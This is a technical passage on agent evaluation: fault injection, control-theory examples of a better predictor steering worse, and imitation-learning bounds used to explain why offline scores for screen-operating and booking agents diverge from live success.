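Software engineers have long tested systems in this way. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) borrows from chaos engineering, which grew out of Netflix's practice of causing failures in its own running systems to check that they could handle them. Of the six earlier agent benchmarks the paper lists, five inject no faults and one injects them only in part.

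Iannillo and Owotogbe (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, built a program that sits between an agent and its tools and makes calls fail on a reproducible schedule. Across 1,350 test cells, covering two model sizes and three agent frameworks, faults lowered the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model kept no more of its score than the smaller one. But many of these faults were permanent, and an agent can't recover by retrying a tool that never works again. To estimate how an agent behaves after a single failure, the tester needs brief faults. The injector in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) can produce them, because it makes one chosen call fail and has a separate setting for the calls that follow.

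The order of excitation counts the coefficients that a signal can separate in a linear model, so it doesn't carry over to agents. It can mislead even in simple nonlinear plants. A random signal that switches between +1 and −1 is persistently exciting of every order, but its square is always 1, so it can't be used to detect an effect that depends on the square of the input. In *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems*, Boroujeni, Meroi and colleagues (2025) add a persistently exciting signal to nonlinear loops, but they prove that their estimates converge to the true plant only when it is linear. For a website, a tester has to decide which pages and mistakes matter and probe those.

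### How many errors to insert

Suppose an agent's error rates are e0 = 0.01 after a correct step and e1 = 0.5 after a wrong one, so 1.96% of its steps are wrong in the long run. A tester who wants to observe 100 steps that follow an error can run the agent for about 5,100 ordinary steps, or insert 100 errors and record the step after each. Either way, the estimate of e1 has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 0.05.

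Inserting errors saves more effort the better the agent is. If e0 were 0.001, the tester would need about 50,000 ordinary steps but still only 100 inserted errors. As with the tank, good behavior produces uninformative records, because an agent that rarely errs gives few chances to see how it recovers.

The offline test gives e0, and the inserted errors give an estimate of 0.5 for e1. Two standard errors either side of that estimate correspond to a long-run error rate between 1.6% and 2.4%. For an agent with e1 = 0.8, such as agent B, 100 inserted errors give a range of 3.4% to 7.7%, so agents whose errors persist need larger samples for an equally precise estimate.

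The tester also has to decide what counts as recovery. *When to Intervene?* (2026) describes an agent that has found a suitable product but keeps switching between two product pages. It may later resume the task without diagnosing the problem. Counting only the errors that an agent acknowledges would miss such cases, so checking whether the next step is correct is safer.

### When inserted errors differ from the agent's own

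All this assumes that an agent responds to an inserted error as it would to its own, which is doubtful. A language model that has misread a date may misread it again when it checks the form, but it may detect the error at once if a tester entered the wrong date.

An agent with fixed parameters responds in the same way to the same history, so an inserted error would be a perfect substitute for a real one if it left the same history. That history includes any reasoning the agent wrote before acting. If the reasoning says "Friday" and the next action selects Saturday, the agent has a clue to the error that its own mistake might not have given it. The inserted error must also change the site, because a recorded click on Saturday followed by a page showing Friday is another clue.

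How often an agent recovers depends heavily on the kind of error. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) studied agents whose outputs were corrupted by simulated hardware faults. The agents completed the task after 3.3% to 25.9% of malformed tool calls, but never after a "token storm", in which the model repeats one token until it reaches its output limit. They never recovered from token storms partly because the test environment ends a run when a turn contains no valid action. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often an agent recovers from a mistake such as choosing the wrong date.

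Many inserted faults are also easier to notice than an agent's own mistakes. A failed tool call often returns an error message, whereas a booking site accepts Saturday without one. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* distinguishes these loud failures from silent ones, such as a shortened search result, which give the agent no error to reflect on. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) reports that agents behave differently depending on how the same error is delivered. A test that uses only loud failures could therefore underestimate e1.

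Inserted errors also differ from the agent's own in where they occur. Suppose half of an agent's own mistakes happen on the hardest tenth of pages, and it errs again after 90% of mistakes on those pages and 40% of mistakes elsewhere. Errors inserted at random steps would give an e1 of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.45. The agent's own mistakes would give 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.65. The tester can correct for this by weighting the results from each kind of page by its share of the agent's real mistakes.

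A comparison condition can show whether the editing itself affects the agent. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) uses prompts that specify a minimal, fluent edit for each error, and it includes a separate condition that changes only the presentation of the text. If agents also do worse in that condition, the tester can't attribute the whole effect to the error.

Errors sampled from the agent itself are the closest substitute for the errors it makes in ordinary runs. At steps drawn from those runs, a tester can sample the agent's next action many times, keep the wrong ones and let the run continue from there. With e0 = 0.01, finding 100 errors this way takes about 10,000 samples, more than the 5,100 steps of ordinary running. But the tester has to carry out only the wrong actions, which helps if steps in the environment are slow or expensive. The method works only if the tester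 can return the environment to an earlier state and reliably recognize errors.

If that is impractical, a few ordinary runs can serve as a check on the inserted errors. For the agent with e1 = 0.5, a thousand ordinary steps would include about 20 that follow a real error, enough to estimate e1 with a standard error of 0.11. That would be precise enough to distinguish 0.5 from a true value of 0.85, but probably not from 0.6.

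## Prediction accuracy and control: why the better predictor can steer worse

An engineer can fit a model of a plant if the inputs excite it enough, but no model of a real plant is exact. Engineers usually choose among models by comparing their prediction errors on recorded data, which amounts to an offline score. The model with the smaller error can still lead to worse control, even when the plant is simple and linear and the engineer knows its equations completely.

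### Similar alone, different in a loop

Suppose a plant's output y responds to its input u according to

dy/dt = −y + 100u,

with time in seconds. Without input, y decays to zero, and one unit of steady input eventually raises it to 100. Engineers write this plant as a transfer function, 100/(s + 1), in which s stands for the rate of change. Reversing one sign gives dy/dt = y + 100u, or 100/(s − 1). That plant is unstable on its own, because any deviation grows by a factor of 2.7 every second.

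Unit feedback sets the input to the difference between a target r and the output, so u = r − y. The two equations become

dy/dt = −101y + 100r and dy/dt = −99y + 100r.

With a target of 1, the stable plant settles at 0.99 and the unstable one at 1.01, both in about a twentieth of a second. The feedback acts roughly a hundred times faster than either plant drifts on its own, so the direction of the drift has little effect on the result.

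Suppose the stable plant also has two short lags of 0.025 seconds each, which makes its transfer function 100/((s + 1)(0.025s + 1)²). Given one unit of steady input, the output climbs to 100 over several seconds with or without the lags, and the two outputs never differ by more than 5. JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?* shows that a little measurement noise makes it very difficult to tell which plant produced a given record. Under unit feedback, however, the plant without lags settles, while the plant with lags oscillates about seven times a second, and its swings double in size every half second. The lags add up to 0.05 seconds, about five times as long as the feedback takes to correct an error in the plant without them, so each correction arrives late and pushes the output past the target.

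The Routh test, a standard check for stability, confirms this without a simulation. The behavior of the loop depends on the polynomial (s + 1)(0.025s + 1)² + 100, which multiplies out to

0.000625s³ + 0.050625s² + 1.05s + 101.

A loop whose characteristic polynomial is a cubic with positive coefficients is stable only if the product of the two middle coefficients exceeds the product of the outer two. Here the middle product is 0.0532 and the outer product is 0.0631, so the loop is unstable. If the gain is k instead of 100, the last coefficient is 1 + k, and the loop is stable for k below about 84. JuliaControl cuts the feedback to a fifth, equivalent to k = 20, and gets a well-damped response.

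A model that omits the lags is therefore good enough for designing a gentle controller but not an aggressive one. More generally, Gevers writes in *Modelling, Identification and Control* that arbitrarily small modeling errors can cause arbitrarily bad closed-loop performance, and that the risk rises with the performance the engineer wants. Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Robust Control, H∞, ν and Glover-McFarlane*, give the example of a distillation column with two inputs. A controller that inverts the column's model gives smooth responses as long as the model is right. If one valve delivers 20% more than the model assumes and the other 20% less, the outputs overshoot by 500%.

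### A distance that takes feedback into account

Both pairs of plants come from *Robust Performance*, a chapter of Åström and Murray's textbook *Feedback Systems*, which uses them to introduce a better measure of similarity, the Vinnicombe metric or ν-gap. Let P₁ and P₂ be the responses of two plants at a given frequency, written as complex numbers that record both the size and the timing of the response. The ν-gap is the largest value, over all frequencies, of

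|P₁ − P₂| / √((1 + |P₁|²)(1 + |P₂|²)).

The ν-gap lies between 0 and 1. A further condition on unstable behavior sets the gap to 1 for some pairs that the formula alone would wrongly rate as close. At frequencies where both responses are large, the denominator is also large, so even a big difference counts for little, which is appropriate because strong feedback suppresses such differences. Where both responses are tiny, their difference is tiny too. The ν-gap therefore depends mostly on frequencies where the responses are moderate, and where a delay can turn a correction into a push in the wrong direction.

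| Plant compared with 100/(s + 1) | Largest difference in response without feedback | ν-gap | Behavior under unit feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100/(s − 1) | Infinite | 0.02 | Nearly identical |
| 100/((s + 1)(0.025s + 1)²) | 4.84 | 0.89 | Unstable |

These values are JuliaControl's. (The textbook prints 0.98 instead of 0.89, apparently by mistake.)

The ν-gap can also be used to guarantee stability. Every stable loop has a stability margin between 0 and 1, which describes how much the plant could change before the loop might become unstable. Bernharsson and Åström give the theorem that a controller also stabilizes any other plant whose ν-gap from the original is smaller than this margin. For 100/(s + 1) under unit feedback, the margin is 0.71, so the guarantee covers 100/(s − 1), whose gap is 0.02, but not the plant with lags. When the gap is above the margin, the loop may still be stable,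 but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

To use the theorem, an engineer needs a linear plant and either its frequency response or a bound on its distance from the model. Nobody can calculate a ν-gap between a real website and a simulated one. But the metric works because the harm a model's error does depends on the feedback around it, and that holds more widely.

### Fitting a model for its purpose

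Until the late 1980s, engineers usually fitted the best model they could and then designed a controller as if the model were exact. Gevers (2005) points out in *Identification for Control* that an exact model would be best for every purpose, but the quality of an approximate model depends on what it is for. Since about 1990, the field of identification for control has tried to make models accurate where errors would harm the controller, while tolerating errors elsewhere.

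Such a model can be much simpler than the plant. In a compact disc player, two control loops keep the laser on the track and in focus. A detailed physical model of the mechanism would have an order of about 150, meaning that it would need roughly 150 quantities to describe the mechanism's state. *Modelling, Identification and Control* reports that engineers fitted a 16th-order model for control, using 2,000 closed-loop samples, and that the resulting controller performed excellently.

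The method is circular, though, because the errors that matter depend on the controller, and the engineer designs the controller from the model. In practice, engineers repeatedly fit a model to data from the current loop, design a new controller, and run it to collect data for the next model. This process doesn't always converge and can drift toward a controller that makes the loop unstable, so researchers have developed checks to run before each change. Simulated environments for testing agents pose a similar problem, because the situations they must simulate accurately depend on the agent.

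### Objective mismatch

A version of this problem arises in model-based reinforcement learning, where a program learns a model of its environment, then uses it to choose actions that should earn a high reward. Training improves the model's predictions of the next state but doesn't take the reward into account. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* and measured it on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged "half cheetah" run.

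Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models for the first task and 2,400 for the second, and compared each model's likelihood (how probable it made the recorded next states) with the reward it earned in control. Models with a higher likelihood on recordings of expert runs tended to earn more, but there was no clear trend on data spread over the whole range of states and actions. Accuracy was therefore more informative about reward when measured in the situations that good control produces, which agrees with the reasoning behind identification for control.

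They also searched for a model that predicted well but controlled badly. Starting from a pole-balancing model that earned a reward of 176, they adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. Along an expert run, the altered model led to nearly the same planned actions as the original, except around one moment. This proves that such models exist, but not that ordinary training often produces them. The weak relation among the thousands of normally trained models is better evidence on that question.

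As a remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to training data close to an expert run. This improved control when data were scarce, but it requires a good run before a good controller exists. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) finds that none of the earlier work it discusses directly addresses the underlying mismatch.

### A robot that steers by its own estimate

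An offline test may predict control performance better if the model receives the same information during the test as it does in use. Raghavan and Singh (2026), in *Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?*, tested this with a simulated two-wheeled robot that follows a figure-eight path. The robot estimates its position from motion sensors, which drift, and from intermittent readings of known landmarks. Its controller steers by this estimate, so an error changes where the robot goes and what it observes next.

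Raghavan and Singh compared six estimators. Dead reckoning uses only the motion sensors. An extended Kalman filter also uses the landmarks and weights each source by its expected reliability. The other four are neural networks that correct the output of one of these two. The 24 sensing conditions differed in the noise in the landmark readings, the number of landmarks, the bias in the motion sensors and the length of outages in which the robot received no landmark readings.

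In one offline test, a replay, every estimator processed the same recorded run, including the landmark readings, as if its own actions had produced those inputs. In the other, a rollout without measurements, the estimators started from points in that run and tracked the robot for 20 steps, or two seconds, using only the motion sensors. Raghavan and Singh then let each estimator steer the robot and measured how far the robot strayed from the path.

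Position error in replay had a rank correlation of 0.923 with this tracking error, and the estimator with the lowest replay error was also the best in the loop in 19 of the 24 conditions. For the rollout without measurements, the correlation was 0.774, and the estimator with the lowest error was the best in the loop in 6 conditions. A random choice among the six estimators would be right in 4 on average. The wrong choices added little tracking error, however. Averaged over all conditions, choosing by the rollout test added 2.7 centimeters and choosing by replay added 0.5.

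The correlations pool all 144 combinations of estimator and condition, so they could mostly reflect obvious differences, such as dead reckoning being far worse than the Kalman filter. But replay also did better within individual conditions, with a median correlation of 0.943 against 0.800.

Unlike replay, the rollout test covered a fixed number of steps and withheld the landmarks. Raghavan and Singh varied both the rollout length and the interval between landmark corrections to separate the effects of these two differences. The table gives the rank correlation with tracking error at the two extremes.

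| Length of rollout | Landmark corrections at every step | No landmark corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 0.92 | At least 0.90 |
| 20 steps | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| 80 steps | 0.90 | 0.32 |

Long rollouts were nearly as informative as short ones if landmark corrections continued. Without corrections, the 80-step test missed the best estimator in all 24 conditions. An estimator that drifts badly over eight seconds may steer well if a landmark corrects it every tenth of a second, so the test without landmarks penalizes it for a weakness that rarely matters in use. The interval between corrections affected the choice of the best estimator more than the ranking of all six. With 20-step rollouts, the test missed the best estimator 5 times when corrections came at every step and 19 times when they came at every fifth step.

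Replay worked here partly because it preserves some of the feedback. An estimator's past errors remain in its internal state and affect its later estimates, so the test shows how well it recovers from them. The only feedback missing is the effect of the estimate on the robot's path. The offline test of the booking agent, by contrast, replaces the agent's past actions with the recorded ones, which removes its errors from the history.

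Even so, a single error figure leaves out the pattern of the error, which also affects control. Raghavan and Singh fed the controller five artificial error patterns, all with a root-mean-square size of 0.30 meters. An error that alternated rapidly led to 0.25 meters of tracking error, while a lasting offset after an outage led to 0.64 meters. The robot can't respond fully to a rapid alternation, so much of it averages out. A lasting offset moves the whole path, and feedback can't remove it because the controller has no other information about where the robot is. An error in heading alone, with no position error, led to 0.29 meters of tracking error.

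Replay's advantage also depended on the controller. In an appendix, Raghavan and Singh repeated the comparison with a controller that follows the path on a fixed schedule. Replay still had the highest rank correlation, at 0.853, but it missed the best estimator in 18 conditions, compared with 15 for the rollout without measurements, and the estimators it chose performed worse on average. They also tried a rollout in which the predicted position drove the controller, which is closer to real use. Without landmark corrections, this rollout did worst, with a correlation of 0.743 and 20 misses. Adding the controller to an offline test can make the test less informative if the corrections that the controller normally relies on are missing.

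### A lander that crashes as its model improves

Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, found no offline measure that worked. They studied LunarLander, a simple game in which a spacecraft with four possible actions has to land softly on a pad. They trained a neural network on 872 episodes flown by people to predict the next observation and the reward. At every step of a new flight, a planner used the network to simulate hundreds of 25-step action sequences, refined the most promising ones and carried out the first action of the best one. It then planned again from the next real observation.

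They saved the network every 5 epochs (passes through the training data) and tested each of the 100 saved versions on 20 flights. In one training run, the average return (total reward per flight) peaked at +153 around epoch 310 and collapsed after epoch 380, while the validation loss (error on held-out recordings) kept falling. Five of eight training runs with different random seeds collapsed. Even with the same seed, data and settings, a run collapsed on one model of graphics card, with a final average return of −32, but not on another, where the final average return was +158.

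In the first two versions of the paper, Smolyanskiy and Shock claimed that a measure they had devised, the reward observability fraction, could pick good versions of the network offline, but they withdrew the claim in a later revision. The measure describes how far the network's reward prediction depends on things that upcoming observations would reveal. Its rank correlation with the return was −0.71 in the one training run they had initially analyzed, but ranged from −0.55 to +0.79 in further runs.

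The revision also describes a wider search, in which Smolyanskiy and Shock summarized each of 27 offline metrics in four ways, such as its average and its trend over training, and checked whether any of the 108 summaries predicted collapse across 17 training runs. With so many candidates and so few runs, some will correlate strongly with collapse by luck. A permutation test accounts for this by shuffling the outcomes among the runs and recording the best correlation among all the candidates after each shuffle. None of the 108 exceeded the resulting thresholds, which lay between 0.755 and 0.882. The strongest candidate, the trend in the error of predicted total reward, had a correlation of 0.82. On 12 new runs, its correlations with the two measures of collapse were −0.17 and −0.09.

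The thresholds are so high that this test could easily miss moderately good predictors. A metric with a true correlation of 0.6 would probably have failed too, although it could still help a tester decide which versions to fly first. The evidence against the strongest candidate is better because that candidate failed on new data.

### Why one study found a useful measure and the other did not

Smolyanskiy and Shock's 27 metrics included tests both with and without corrections from new observations. Five measured errors while the network received each new observation, as it does between plans, and nine measured errors over 25 steps without observations, as in the planner's imagined flights. But the metrics were all based on actions that people had taken, whereas in use the planner chose the actions itself, over hundreds of steps. By contrast, Raghavan and Singh's estimators were all used with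 the same controller on the same path, so a recorded run probably resembled the runs that most of them would produce.

A planner might also do more damage than a fixed controller because its search for actions with a high predicted reward can lead it to actions whose reward the network overestimates. Smolyanskiy and Shock looked for signs of this and found little. The planner's imagined flights stayed about as close to the training data in collapsing runs as in healthy ones, and its plans had a similar predicted advantage over human actions in both. These checks started before the lander touched the ground, so they could have missed errors during the landing.

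The studies also differed in the systems they compared. The robot's estimators ranged from dead reckoning to neural networks built on a Kalman filter, and their tracking errors under normal sensing ranged from 0.16 to 1.05 meters. Smolyanskiy and Shock mostly compared copies of one design, which are harder to tell apart offline. Similarly, in Cowling's work with robot arms, offline error didn't distinguish between policies of the same type trained on equal amounts of data.

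Finally, tracking error builds up throughout a run, so every part of a recording contains information about it, while the lander's return depends heavily on how the flight ends. A crash carries a 100-point penalty, but when the network predicted a crash up to 25 steps ahead, it predicted a penalty of only 7 to 10 points. It underestimated the penalty in healthy runs too, so this error can't explain why only some runs collapsed. But it suggests that average prediction error is a poor guide to accuracy in the few moments that decide the outcome.

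Both tasks are small. The robot's state consists of three numbers and the lander's observation of eight, and neither task uses camera images or a real machine. One counterexample is enough to prove that lower prediction error doesn't guarantee better control, but these experiments can't show how often a better predictor controls worse in larger systems. Their positive findings also need checking in each new setting. Replay no longer picked the best estimator when Raghavan and Singh changed the controller. When Smolyanskiy and Shock used the same eight seeds on a second simulated task, Reacher, in which an arm moves its tip to a target, none of the runs collapsed.

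## Coverage: errors that lead to unrecorded situations

Coverage is the degree to which recorded situations include those that the tested agent will reach. In the lander study, the planner chose its own actions, so it may have reached situations missing from the human pilots' recordings. An agent that imitates a person can reach an unrecorded situation as soon as it makes a mistake. The theory of imitation learning, in which a program (the learner) learns to act from an expert's demonstrations, describes how much this can worsen the learner's performance.

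### How a 1% error rate can cost half the task

Suppose an expert never errs, and a learner departs from the expert's action with probability ε₁ at the first step of the expert's runs, ε₂ at the second, and so on. The average of these probabilities over all T steps is ε, an offline score, so they add up to T·ε. Each wrong step adds 1 to the learner's loss.

Until its first error, the learner sees what the expert would have seen. The chance that its first error comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t. That error can spoil step t and every later step, which is at most T steps. Adding up the possibilities gives

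extra cost ≤ T·ε₁ + T·ε₂ + … + T·ε_T = ε·T².

Ross and Bagnell proved this bound in 2010. With T = 50 and ε = 0.01, it allows 25 wrong steps out of 50. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that some problems reach this limit. For instance, a learner might err at the first step half the time and be unable to recover, but never err anywhere else on the expert's path. Its average error on the expert's states is still 1%.

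| What an error does to later steps | Expected wrong steps out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (agent A) | 0.5 |
| The next step is wrong with probability 0.8 (agent B) | 2.2 |
| All later steps are wrong; the first error is equally likely at any step reached | 10.9 |
| All later steps are wrong; errors start only at the first step | 25 |

All four learners have an offline error of 1%. The number of wrong steps grows with the square of the task length T only if errors last until the end of the task. Agent B's errors last five steps on average however long the task is, so for long tasks its number of wrong steps grows in proportion to T. Even in the worst case, quadratic growth can't continue past T = 100, where the bound equals the total number of steps in the task.

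### Training on the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), starts by training a learner on the expert's demonstrations. The learner then acts, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. DAgger adds these labeled states to the data, retrains the learner and repeats. Ross and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies has an extra cost of at most u·T·ε plus a constant that doesn't grow with T.

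Here u is the largest extra cost of a single wrong action if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The proof starts with a run that the learner controls throughout and replaces the learner with the expert one step at a time, beginning with the last step. Each replacement lowers the cost by at most u if the learner would have erred at that step, and doesn't lower it otherwise. Over T steps, the learner's cost therefore exceeds the expert's by at most u·T·ε.

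Setting u = 1, T = 50 and ε = 0.01 and ignoring the constant gives 0.5 wrong steps instead of 25. But ε now measures error on the states the learner visits, including those after its own mistakes. A learner with 1% error on these states is better than one with 1% error on the expert's states, and it may be much harder to train.

The bound also depends on u, which reflects how easily the expert could recover from a mistake. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is a small constant. For example, correcting a wrong date in an unsubmitted form takes one or two extra actions. But a nonrefundable booking for the wrong date can't be undone, so u could be as large as T, which would make the bound 25 again. The learner's own skill at recovery affects ε, not u.

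The u·T·ε bound applies to any policy, however it was trained, so it is also useful in testing. If an agent acts and an expert grades its choice in each state it reaches, the resulting error rate gives this bound. Grading the agent's choices in the same number of states from the expert's recordings gives only the ε·T² bound.

### When demonstrations are enough

Having an expert label the learner's states throughout training is often too expensive. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked whether learning from demonstrations alone must lead to quadratic growth in error. They found that it often doesn't, provided training uses the logarithmic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner gives to the expert's action. This loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

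Their main result for deterministic experts assumes that the learner can represent the expert exactly and uses the same parameters at every step. After n demonstrations, the performance gap between the learner and the expert is then at most of order T·log(N)/n, where N is the number of policies the learner chooses among. If the learner has separate parameters for each step, the gap is again of order T².

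The improvement comes from analyzing whole runs instead of single steps. With shared parameters, a longer demonstration contains more examples of the same rule, so the chance that the learner departs from the expert at any point in a run is of order log(N)/n, regardless of the run's length. A departure adds at most T to the total loss. Foster and colleagues also prove that, under these conditions, methods like DAgger can't do better in general, though they can help with particular kinds of policy.

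An expert who sometimes chooses differently in the same situation, as most people do, is harder to imitate. Foster and colleagues show that quadratic growth in the learner's shortfall is then unavoidable in general, but that the growth becomes linear under a condition similar to a small u. In their experiments with a simulated two-legged walker and an Atari game, the shortfall relative to the total reward available didn't grow with the length of the run.

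These results concern how many demonstrations a learner needs. They don't reduce the damage a given ε can do, which is what a tester wants to know. But looking at whole runs helps the tester too. If D is the share of recorded runs in which the agent would depart from a deterministic expert at least once, the extra cost is at most D·T. For example, one agent might err at every step in 1% of 50-step recordings and nowhere else, while another errs exactly once in half of them. The average over steps doesn't distinguish them, since both have a step error of 1%, but the extra cost is at most 0.5 for the first agent and could be 25 for the second.

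### When actions are continuous

The bounds so far count each action as either a match with the expert's or a mistake. But a heater setting or steering angle almost always differs slightly from the expert's, so the size and direction of errors matter.

In the chemical reactor from the section on identifiability, temperature deviations grow by 30% a minute without control. The expert controls it with a gain of 0.8, and two learners imitate the expert with gains of 0.2 and 1.4. At every recorded temperature, both learners' settings differ from the expert's by 0.6 times the deviation, so their offline errors are identical. When the learners control the reactor themselves, the one with gain 1.4 removes 90% of a deviation within a minute, overshooting slightly. With gain 0.2, each deviation grows by 10% a minute and is 117 times its original size after 50 minutes.

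The offline error can still be tiny. If the disturbances have a standard deviation of 0.01 degrees, the expert keeps the temperature within about that distance of the target, and both learners' settings are typically off by only 0.007 units. The growth is exponential instead of quadratic because this model puts no limit on the temperature, whereas the imitation bounds limit the penalty at each step.

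Continuous actions don't always cause this. The simulated walker had them too, and in the water tank a gain of 0.2 is safe. The danger arises when the environment amplifies small deviations and the learner's corrections are too weak to counteract it. Whether this happens depends on more than the average size of the learner's errors.

### A bound that allows for several right answers

On a phone or a website, more than one action can be right, but a record usually credits only one. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, trained agents that operate screens from screenshots, and derived a bound that takes account of both coverage and uncredited actions:

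J ≥ 1 − H·C·(1 − M − η).

J is the agent's probability of completing a task live, and H is the maximum number of steps. M is the offline score, the probability that the agent chooses the recorded action, averaged over recorded states. η is the average probability that it chooses another valid action, which the offline test counts as wrong, so the agent's rate of invalid actions on recorded states is 1 − M − η. The mismatch in states, C, is the largest ratio, across all states, of how often the agent visits a state to how often that state appears in the record.

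The proof assumes that a run can fail only if it contains at least one invalid action. The probability of failure is then at most the sum of the probabilities of an invalid action at each of the H steps. Each state appears at most C times as often in the agent's runs as in the record, so each of these probabilities is at most C·(1 − M − η), and their sum is at most H·C·(1 − M − η).

With H = 20 and C = 1.5, two policies might compare as follows.

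| Offline score M | Uncredited valid actions η | Invalid actions | Lower bound on live success J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | None (the formula gives −0.50) |

The policy with the better offline score has no guarantee, because H·C is 30 here and the bound is informative only if fewer than one action in 30 is invalid. Since this is a lower bound on success, the theorem can show that an agent is good enough but not that it is bad. The policy without a guarantee may still succeed more often than the other, for example if it corrects nearly all its invalid actions.

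The value of C depends on which part of the record the agent's states are compared with. Yang and colleagues compare the states that an agent visits at one step with the whole record, in which all steps are pooled. They also allow the state to include the agent's history, in which case each state belongs to only one step. If every recording has 20 steps, each step supplies a twentieth of the record, so even an agent that behaves exactly like the recorded people has C = 20. The bound becomes 1 − H²·(1 − M − η), which falls with the square of H, as in Ross and Bagnell's result, and 2% invalid actions give −7. Comparing each step with the same step in the record fixes this. The proof still works, a perfect imitator has C = 1, and a value of 1.5 is possible.

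A more serious limitation is the support condition, which requires that the agent never reach a state missing from the record. If it does, C is infinite. The booking agent violates the condition as soon as it presses the clear button, because no recorded person ever saw the form emptied in that way. (Methods that reweight logged data to match a new policy need similar ratios, and have the same problem.)

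Valid actions can violate the condition too. An agent that picks Friday before typing the city reaches a page with a date and no city, which is missing from the record if everyone in it typed the city first. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to much of the behavior counted as valid under η, unless the record includes several routes through each task.

Uncredited actions can mislead a tester even when coverage is perfect. Yang and colleagues give an example with a single decision, in which one action is recorded, another is equally valid and a third causes failure. One policy chooses them with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and a second policy with probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. The second policy has a higher offline score (0.4 versus 0.2) but a lower true success rate (0.5 versus 0.9). Experts could prevent this by judging whether each of the agent's actions is valid instead of comparing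 it with the record. That would measure M + η directly, but only on recorded states.

### How well GUI-Libra's offline scores predicted live success

Yang and colleagues trained their agents partly by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for matching the recorded action. In some runs they also penalized the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the agent's action probabilities have moved from those of an earlier version of the model. They prove that limiting this divergence limits both C and η, which should make offline scores more predictive.

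The limit on C is too loose to use in practice, because it involves dividing by the frequency of the rarest recorded state. With 20 steps, a divergence of at most 0.001 in every state, and 40,000 equally common recorded states, the limit still allows C to grow by nearly 36,000. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the penalty helps.

Yang and colleagues saved versions of two models during training, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They scored each version offline on AndroidControl, a set of recorded phone tasks, and live on AndroidWorld.

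| Versions | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the KL penalty | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Trained without it | 0.63 | 0.53 |

Across all versions, the linear correlation was 0.76, so the offline score clearly helped predict live success. The evidence that the penalty made it a better predictor is weaker. The published p-values imply about 14 versions in each group. With so few, a gap as large as the one between correlations of 0.89 and 0.63 would arise by chance about one time in nine, even if the versions were independent, which successive versions from one training run are not. Pooling two model sizes could also inflate the correlations if the larger model is better on both tests.

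In a separate comparison of 14 variants of the 3-billion-parameter model, which differed in training methods and settings, scores on AndroidControl's high-level tasks had a rank correlation of 0.85 with AndroidWorld success. In these tasks, the agent sees only the overall goal. The correlation was only 0.48 among the eight variants trained with reinforcement learning. As in Cowling's robot study, the offline score separated very different policies more reliably than similar ones.

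One of these variants was trained and run without written reasoning before each action. Its score fell from 55.8% to 48.7% on recorded phone tasks and rose slightly, from 42.7% to 43.4%, on recorded web tasks. Its live success on phones fell by about half, from 25.2% to 12.2%, a larger drop than a tester would have expected from either offline change.

Training can also teach an agent the habits of the people whose actions were recorded. The finished 3-billion-parameter agent scored 57.3% on the recorded phone tasks, just above the 56.5% of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a general model 24 times its size. On live tasks, the general model led 32.2% to 25.2%. The smaller agent's training data included AndroidControl recordings, so it may have learned which of several valid actions those people preferred. That would raise M by lowering η, without making the agent better at the task. However, the live comparison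 used only 115 AndroidWorld tasks, too few to be confident about a seven-point gap.

### When offline scores are too low

Errors in the recorded actions make an offline score too low, as uncredited valid actions do. Yang and colleagues estimate that about 20% of AndroidControl's examples have the wrong action type or screen position. They filtered out such examples before testing, because otherwise an agent that always acted correctly would have lost about a fifth of the points.

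*UItron* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares offline scores for whole tasks with live results on popular Chinese phone apps. The offline test had 109 tasks averaging five steps each. UItron-72B, the larger of the paper's two agents, matched 84.1% of steps but only 47.4% of whole tasks. If errors were independent, an agent with that step score would match about 42% of five-step tasks. In live use, the agent completed 54.1% of tasks, which is above the offline task score and far below the step score. Whether an offline test looks pessimistic or optimistic therefore depends on which score a tester quotes.

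Zeng and colleagues explain the higher live results by the agents' freedom to explore and to return from a wrong step. The size of this effect can be estimated. Let q be the probability that an agent succeeds after leaving the recorded path. If the recorded path still works, then

live success = offline task success + (1 − offline task success) × q.

The table adds the web agent from the survey of computer-use agents mentioned earlier.

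| Agent | Offline task success | Live task success | Implied q |
|---|---|---|---|
| UItron-7B | 40.5% | 44.4% | 7% |
| UItron-72B | 47.4% | 54.1% | 13% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 29.3% | 38.9% | 14% |
| Web agent in the survey | 12% | 36% | 27% |

For the web agent, two-thirds of the live successes would have come from runs that left the recorded path. An offline task score counts every such run as a failure, so it contains no information about q. Two agents with the same offline task score can therefore differ widely in live success.

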